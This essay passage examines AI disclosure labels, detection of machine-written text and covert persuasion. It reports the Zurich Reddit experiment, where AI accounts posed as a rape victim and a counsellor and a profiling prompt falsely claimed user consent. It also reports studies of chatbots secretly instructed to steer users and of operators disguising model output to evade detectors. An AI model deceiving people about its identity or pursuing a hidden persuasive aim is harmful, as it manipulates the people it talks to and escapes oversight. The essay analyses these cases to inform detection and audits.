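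A right to know is easiest to justify for chatbots and automated accounts, where no person takes responsibility for the advice and the provider can easily give notice. It is harder to justify for an edited column, since an editor has accepted responsibility for it. But readers might still care who did the moral thinking, particularly if they read the column because they trust the columnist's judgement. A duty on friends to disclose would be hard to justify, because authorities could enforce it only by inspecting private messages. It would be better for the woman to ask.

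Partial labelling can mislead readers, who may take a missing label as proof that a person wrote the text. Suppose machines write 100 of every 1,000 replies on a forum and half of those carry a label. Of the 950 unlabelled replies, 50 are still machine-written, so a reader who assumes that a person wrote each of them will be wrong about 5% of the time, compared with 10% if no replies were labelled.

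A single label for any use of AI would also mislead, because it would put the pastor who had a model tidy the grammar in the same category as one who forwarded a draft unread. Both might lose the same amount of trust. The woman would learn more from "I decided what to say, and AI helped me word it" than from "AI-generated". None of these experiments tested a label that specific, so nobody knows whether readers would treat the two pastors differently.

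## What detectability can and cannot do against covert persuasion

In covert persuasion, someone uses a machine to influence people while hiding either that a machine is writing or what it is meant to achieve. This differs from the case of a friend who forwards a model's answer without mentioning the model, since the friend usually means well.

Suppose the woman's brother uses a model to answer her forum post under a stranger's name. The reply argues that carers deserve payment and that families should settle such things quietly. He has hidden both the author and the aim. Now suppose she instead asks a chatbot whose company has instructed it to steer people with elderly parents towards a paid care service. She knows that a machine is advising her, but not that the company is using it to sell that service. A style detector might show her that a machine wrote the forum reply, but it wouldn't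 identify her brother. If she used it on the chatbot's advice, it could only confirm that the advice came from a machine, which she already knew.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

The best-known case of hidden authorship took place on r/changemyview, a Reddit community where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters award a "delta" to comments that change their minds. Between November 2024 and March 2025, University of Zurich researchers posted machine-written arguments there while posing as ordinary members.

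Their anonymous draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes three versions. In the first, models saw only the post. In the second, they also received another model's guesses about the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, based on the poster's history. The third used a copy of GPT-4o fine-tuned on comments that had earned deltas, to make it write like the community. For each post, the system produced 16 replies, and an AI judge chose one through a knockout tournament. A researcher also checked the comments for harmful content.

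The accounts used false identities. *META*, by the forum's moderators (CMV Mod Team, 2025), lists accounts that posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The prompt for the profiling model also falsely stated that the users had given informed consent, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

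Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed 1,532 of the comments and found that 43% claimed a personal identity or experience. Garcia and colleagues' readers took the first person as a sign of a human writer, so these claims may have helped hide that a machine wrote the comments. The comments also didn't have to sound like a sympathetic assistant. For example, one that defended Costco's chicken opened with "No way".

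| Source of the comment | Share that earned a delta |
|---|---|
| Models that saw only the post | 16.8% |
| Models with personal details | 18.0% |
| Model trained on the community's style | 9.0% |
| Human members | 2.7% |

The comparison with human members probably makes the machines look more persuasive than they are. Each machine comment was chosen from 16 candidates and could include an invented life story, while the human figure covers every direct reply to a post, including hasty ones. The results also cover only 478 of 1,061 posts, because the researchers discarded those that people later deleted. A delta records only that a poster reported a change of mind at the time, and that change may not last.

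The researchers report that no user suggested that AI had written the comments, but some may have suspected it and kept quiet for fear of breaking the forum's Rule 3. When the moderators announced the experiment, they reassured members that discussing the fake accounts would not break that rule.

Reddit itself noticed more. A spokesperson told Research Live (*Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*) that the company had identified most of the accounts before the researchers came forward. The moderators' list supports this. It names 13 accounts that were still active, and Jaidka and Ahmed put the total at 34, so Reddit had apparently removed about 21. The company has not explained how it identified them, so their prose may not have played any part. Finding the accounts did not reveal their purpose. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, said the company had not known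 about the research.

The researchers contacted the moderators in March 2025, and the moderators told the community on 26 April. The university's ethics committee had earlier advised the team to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. After the moderators complained, the university gave the principal investigator a formal warning and promised stricter reviews. It also called the risks "minimal" and said they did not justify suppressing the results. Lee called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", banned the remaining accounts and announced formal legal demands. The researchers apologised and decided not to publish.

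### How far machine advice moves people

Members of r/changemyview had at least asked for counterarguments. In *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023) tested whether unrequested advice could make people less honest. Participants rolled a die in private and reported the number, knowing that higher numbers paid more. Honest reports would average 3.5.

| What participants read first | Average report |
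|---|---|
| No advice | 3.98 |
| Machine advice to be honest | 4.00 |
| Human advice to be honest | 3.92 |
| Machine advice to lie | 4.59 |
| Human advice to lie | 4.58 |
| Machine advice to lie, with its source disclosed | 4.61 |

Advice to lie worked equally well whether a person or a machine had written it, and disclosing that a machine had written it made no difference. Advice to be honest had no detectable effect. Participants who did not know the source guessed it correctly 49.9% of the time. But the machine advice came from GPT-J, an early open model that the researchers had fine-tuned on the human advice, and coders had removed incoherent texts. GPT-J had no preference tuning, so participants had no assistant-like style to recognise.

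Sebastian Krügel and colleagues reported in 2023 that ChatGPT's advice on whether to sacrifice one life to save five swayed people's moral judgement, even when they knew it came from a chatbot. The advice was inconsistent, and people underestimated how much it influenced them.

Newer models can be more persuasive than expert humans. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people discuss British policy questions by text with a human or a model, without telling them which. Compared with a neutral chat, the models changed opinions by about 14 points on a 100-point scale, while elite debaters, including four world champions, changed them by 8.3 points. In a separate test with real money, talking to a model increased donations to a children's charity by about three times as much as talking to a professional fundraiser did, again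 compared with a neutral chat.

Five to ten months later, the models' effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people who returned, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

The models' advantage seems to have come from supplying more information. They wrote an average of 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the models to human length and speed, people found them more human-like, but the models lost about 4 of their 14 points and only matched debaters who had trained against the AI. An operator who hides these obvious signs of a machine therefore keeps most of its persuasive power.

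Cautious language would have been little help in identifying these models, since they hedged less than the human persuaders. Persuasive machine text may have other recognizable features. In *Large Language Models are as persuasive as humans, but how?*, Carrasco-Farré (2024) compared arguments by Claude 3 Opus with human ones and found the model's had, on average, more complex sentences, a more varied vocabulary and more moral language. But an argument written by a person, such as a philosophy student, might have all three.

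### When only the aim is hidden

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied people who knew they were talking to a chatbot. They built their own platform, gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it, and then secretly changed the chatbot's instructions for some of them. For eight weeks, the altered chatbot argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Another group used an ordinary chatbot for the same period and then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

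Eight weeks of hidden argument moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point in the intended direction, and the open conversation moved it by 21 points. The 1-point shift could easily be chance, since its margin of error runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points. A more sensitive three-question scale did detect a small effect.

The hidden argument had few chances to persuade users. The altered chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered the subject. When the subject came up, the chatbot usually made a brief remark rather than a sustained case.

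Someone seeking moral advice is in a different position, because she raises the subject herself. A smaller experiment in the same study is closer to her situation. Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which they had secretly instructed to present social media favourably to some participants and even-handedly to the rest.

| Set-up | Shift in opinion, in standard deviations |
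|---|---|
| Hidden aim, subject arises by chance over eight weeks | 0.034 |
| Hidden aim, users paid to discuss the subject | 0.168 |
| Open argument in one conversation | 0.36 |

When the conversation was certain to cover the subject, persuasion with a hidden aim had about half the effect of open argument. The topics differ, and forming an opinion about social media is different from deciding what to do with a mother's money. Still, the small effect over eight weeks does little to reassure us about advice that people ask for.

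Style gives little protection against covert persuasion, since the altered and ordinary chatbots both write like machines. Balance can even make a hidden aim less obvious. For example, when the altered chatbot argued against basic income, it often acknowledged the policy's benefits before expressing doubts. A reward model also scored replies with hidden arguments higher than openly persuasive replies to the same messages, so preference tuning might not discourage covert persuasion.

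Users of the altered chatbot were slightly more likely to feel that it was trying to persuade them. The difference was 0.13 standard deviations, compared with 1.55 for the open conversation. That smaller difference gives an AUROC of only 0.54 by the formula used earlier for overlapping scores, so one user's suspicion would provide almost no evidence. Those users were also a little less willing to keep using the chatbot, which gives companies a commercial reason not to alter chatbots this way.

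Velez and colleagues recommend independent audits that look for changes in a chatbot's answers to the same questions. An auditor can detect such changes much more easily than a single user can. If the altered chatbot raises a subject in 3.4% of ordinary conversations, an auditor who holds 100 similar conversations has a 97% chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.966¹⁰⁰). One mention doesn't prove that the chatbot was altered, but the auditor can compare how often the subject comes up with how often it does in an earlier version or a rival product. This works only if the company gives auditors the same chatbot it gives everyone else.

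### Whether labels reduce persuasion

Disclosure rules are meant to tell people when they are dealing with a machine, but knowing this may not make them harder to persuade. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), messages about public policies moved readers' views by an average of 9.74 percentage points. Almost 95% of participants who saw a label naming an AI or human author believed it. The labels had no significant effect on how far readers' views moved, how accurate they thought the message was, or whether they intended to share it.

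Earlier results were mixed. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which people judged the same arguments less persuasive with an AI label than with a human one. This need not conflict with the newer result, because readers can think less of a source and rate its arguments as less persuasive, but still change their opinion. Osborne and Bailey's participants rated dating advice lower when they thought it came from ChatGPT, but the study did not test whether they would have followed it. Leib and colleagues did measure behaviour, and found no effect of disclosure.

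A label saying "AI" also leaves out the persuader's aim, which may matter more. Velez and colleagues cite research by Matthew DiGiuseppe and Joshua Robison in which models became less persuasive when people perceived them as politically biased. For the woman using the chatbot, "this company earns money from care services" would probably be a more useful warning than "AI-generated".

### Ten messages from one account

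Weak evidence from single messages can add up to strong evidence across many. Suppose the style of each of ten messages is twice as likely if a machine wrote them as if a person did. If the messages are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply to 2¹⁰, or 1,024. A moderator who began with a 1% suspicion that a machine wrote them (odds of 1 to 99) would end at about 91% (odds of about 10 to 1).

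However, messages from one account are not independent. A retired counsellor who hedges and offers sympathy in one reply will probably do so in the next nine, so multiplying all ten ratios counts the same habit ten times.

The bell-curve model used earlier shows how much this matters. Suppose that, for people and machines alike, the scores of any two messages by the same author have a correlation of ρ around their group's average. The combined likelihood ratio of *n* messages is then the product of the separate ratios raised to the power 1/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ). For the ten messages:

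| Correlation between messages | Equivalent number of independent messages | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability of a machine, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,024 | 91% |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 38 | 28% |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 6.5 | 6% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 3.5 | 3% |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 between a detector's errors on the same person's messages reduces near-certainty to moderate suspicion. Developers can miss this problem if they test the detector on unrelated texts by thousands of authors, because its mistakes are then spread among many people. On a forum, the same careful writers would trigger false alarms repeatedly. Before acting against an account, a moderator needs to know how often the detector wrongly flags a person's whole posting history, not just a single message. The moderator also has to count the messages that look human, because picking the ten most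 machine-like replies out of a hundred would make many innocent members look guilty.

Comparing accounts can provide better evidence. Strangers' writing habits tend to be independent, so if thirty supposed strangers share an odd phrase, they may be the same author. They might also be different people who use the same assistant to polish their posts.

A detector too weak to judge a single comment can help measure a trend. Ibrahim and Zaki applied Fast-DetectGPT, which could reliably recognise only GPT-4o's replies, to 223,775 Reddit comments. They estimated that machine-written comments had fallen by 5.7% in communities where people seek information, relative to other communities. This method can show whether machine text is spreading faster in one kind of community than another, but not who posted it.

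### Careless and careful operators

An operator who leaves a model on its default settings and posts hundreds of replies runs the greatest risk of detection. In van Nuenen's test, instructions to imitate a forum removed about half of the gap in hedging, and fine-tuning on an author's books cut Pangram's detection rate from 97% to 3%. A careful operator can therefore remove much of the evidence in the prose.

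Such disguises may make a model less persuasive. In the Zurich experiment, the model trained to write like the community earned deltas about half as often as the other two versions, which lacked that training. The difference is only just larger than chance would readily explain, and those two versions also used a different mix of models, so the training may not be the cause. Hackenburg and colleagues' limits on length and speed are better evidence that hiding a machine can make it less persuasive. Detection may therefore help even when it catches nobody, if fear of it makes operators choose less persuasive methods.

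A large campaign also leaves evidence beyond its writing style. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) examines a social network for AI agents, where four accounts produced 32.4% of all comments. The researchers concluded that one person controlled all four. A search for repetitive writing would have missed these accounts because their comments were more varied than those of typical accounts, but their total of 131,399 comments was hard to overlook.

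The Zurich accounts were far less conspicuous, but their activity also had a pattern. Jaidka and Ahmed count 1,532 comments in 1,515 discussions, so the accounts almost never commented twice in the same discussion. That seems unusual for a debating forum, where people normally defend their arguments, but the released archive may not contain everything the accounts posted.

The woman's brother needs only one reply. He could ask a model for three blunt sentences and post them from a new account that he never uses again. A moderator would have no history to examine and too little text for most detectors. The woman would do better to check the reply's claims. If the supposed stranger assures her that her mother must have agreed to pay the rent, she can ask her mother.
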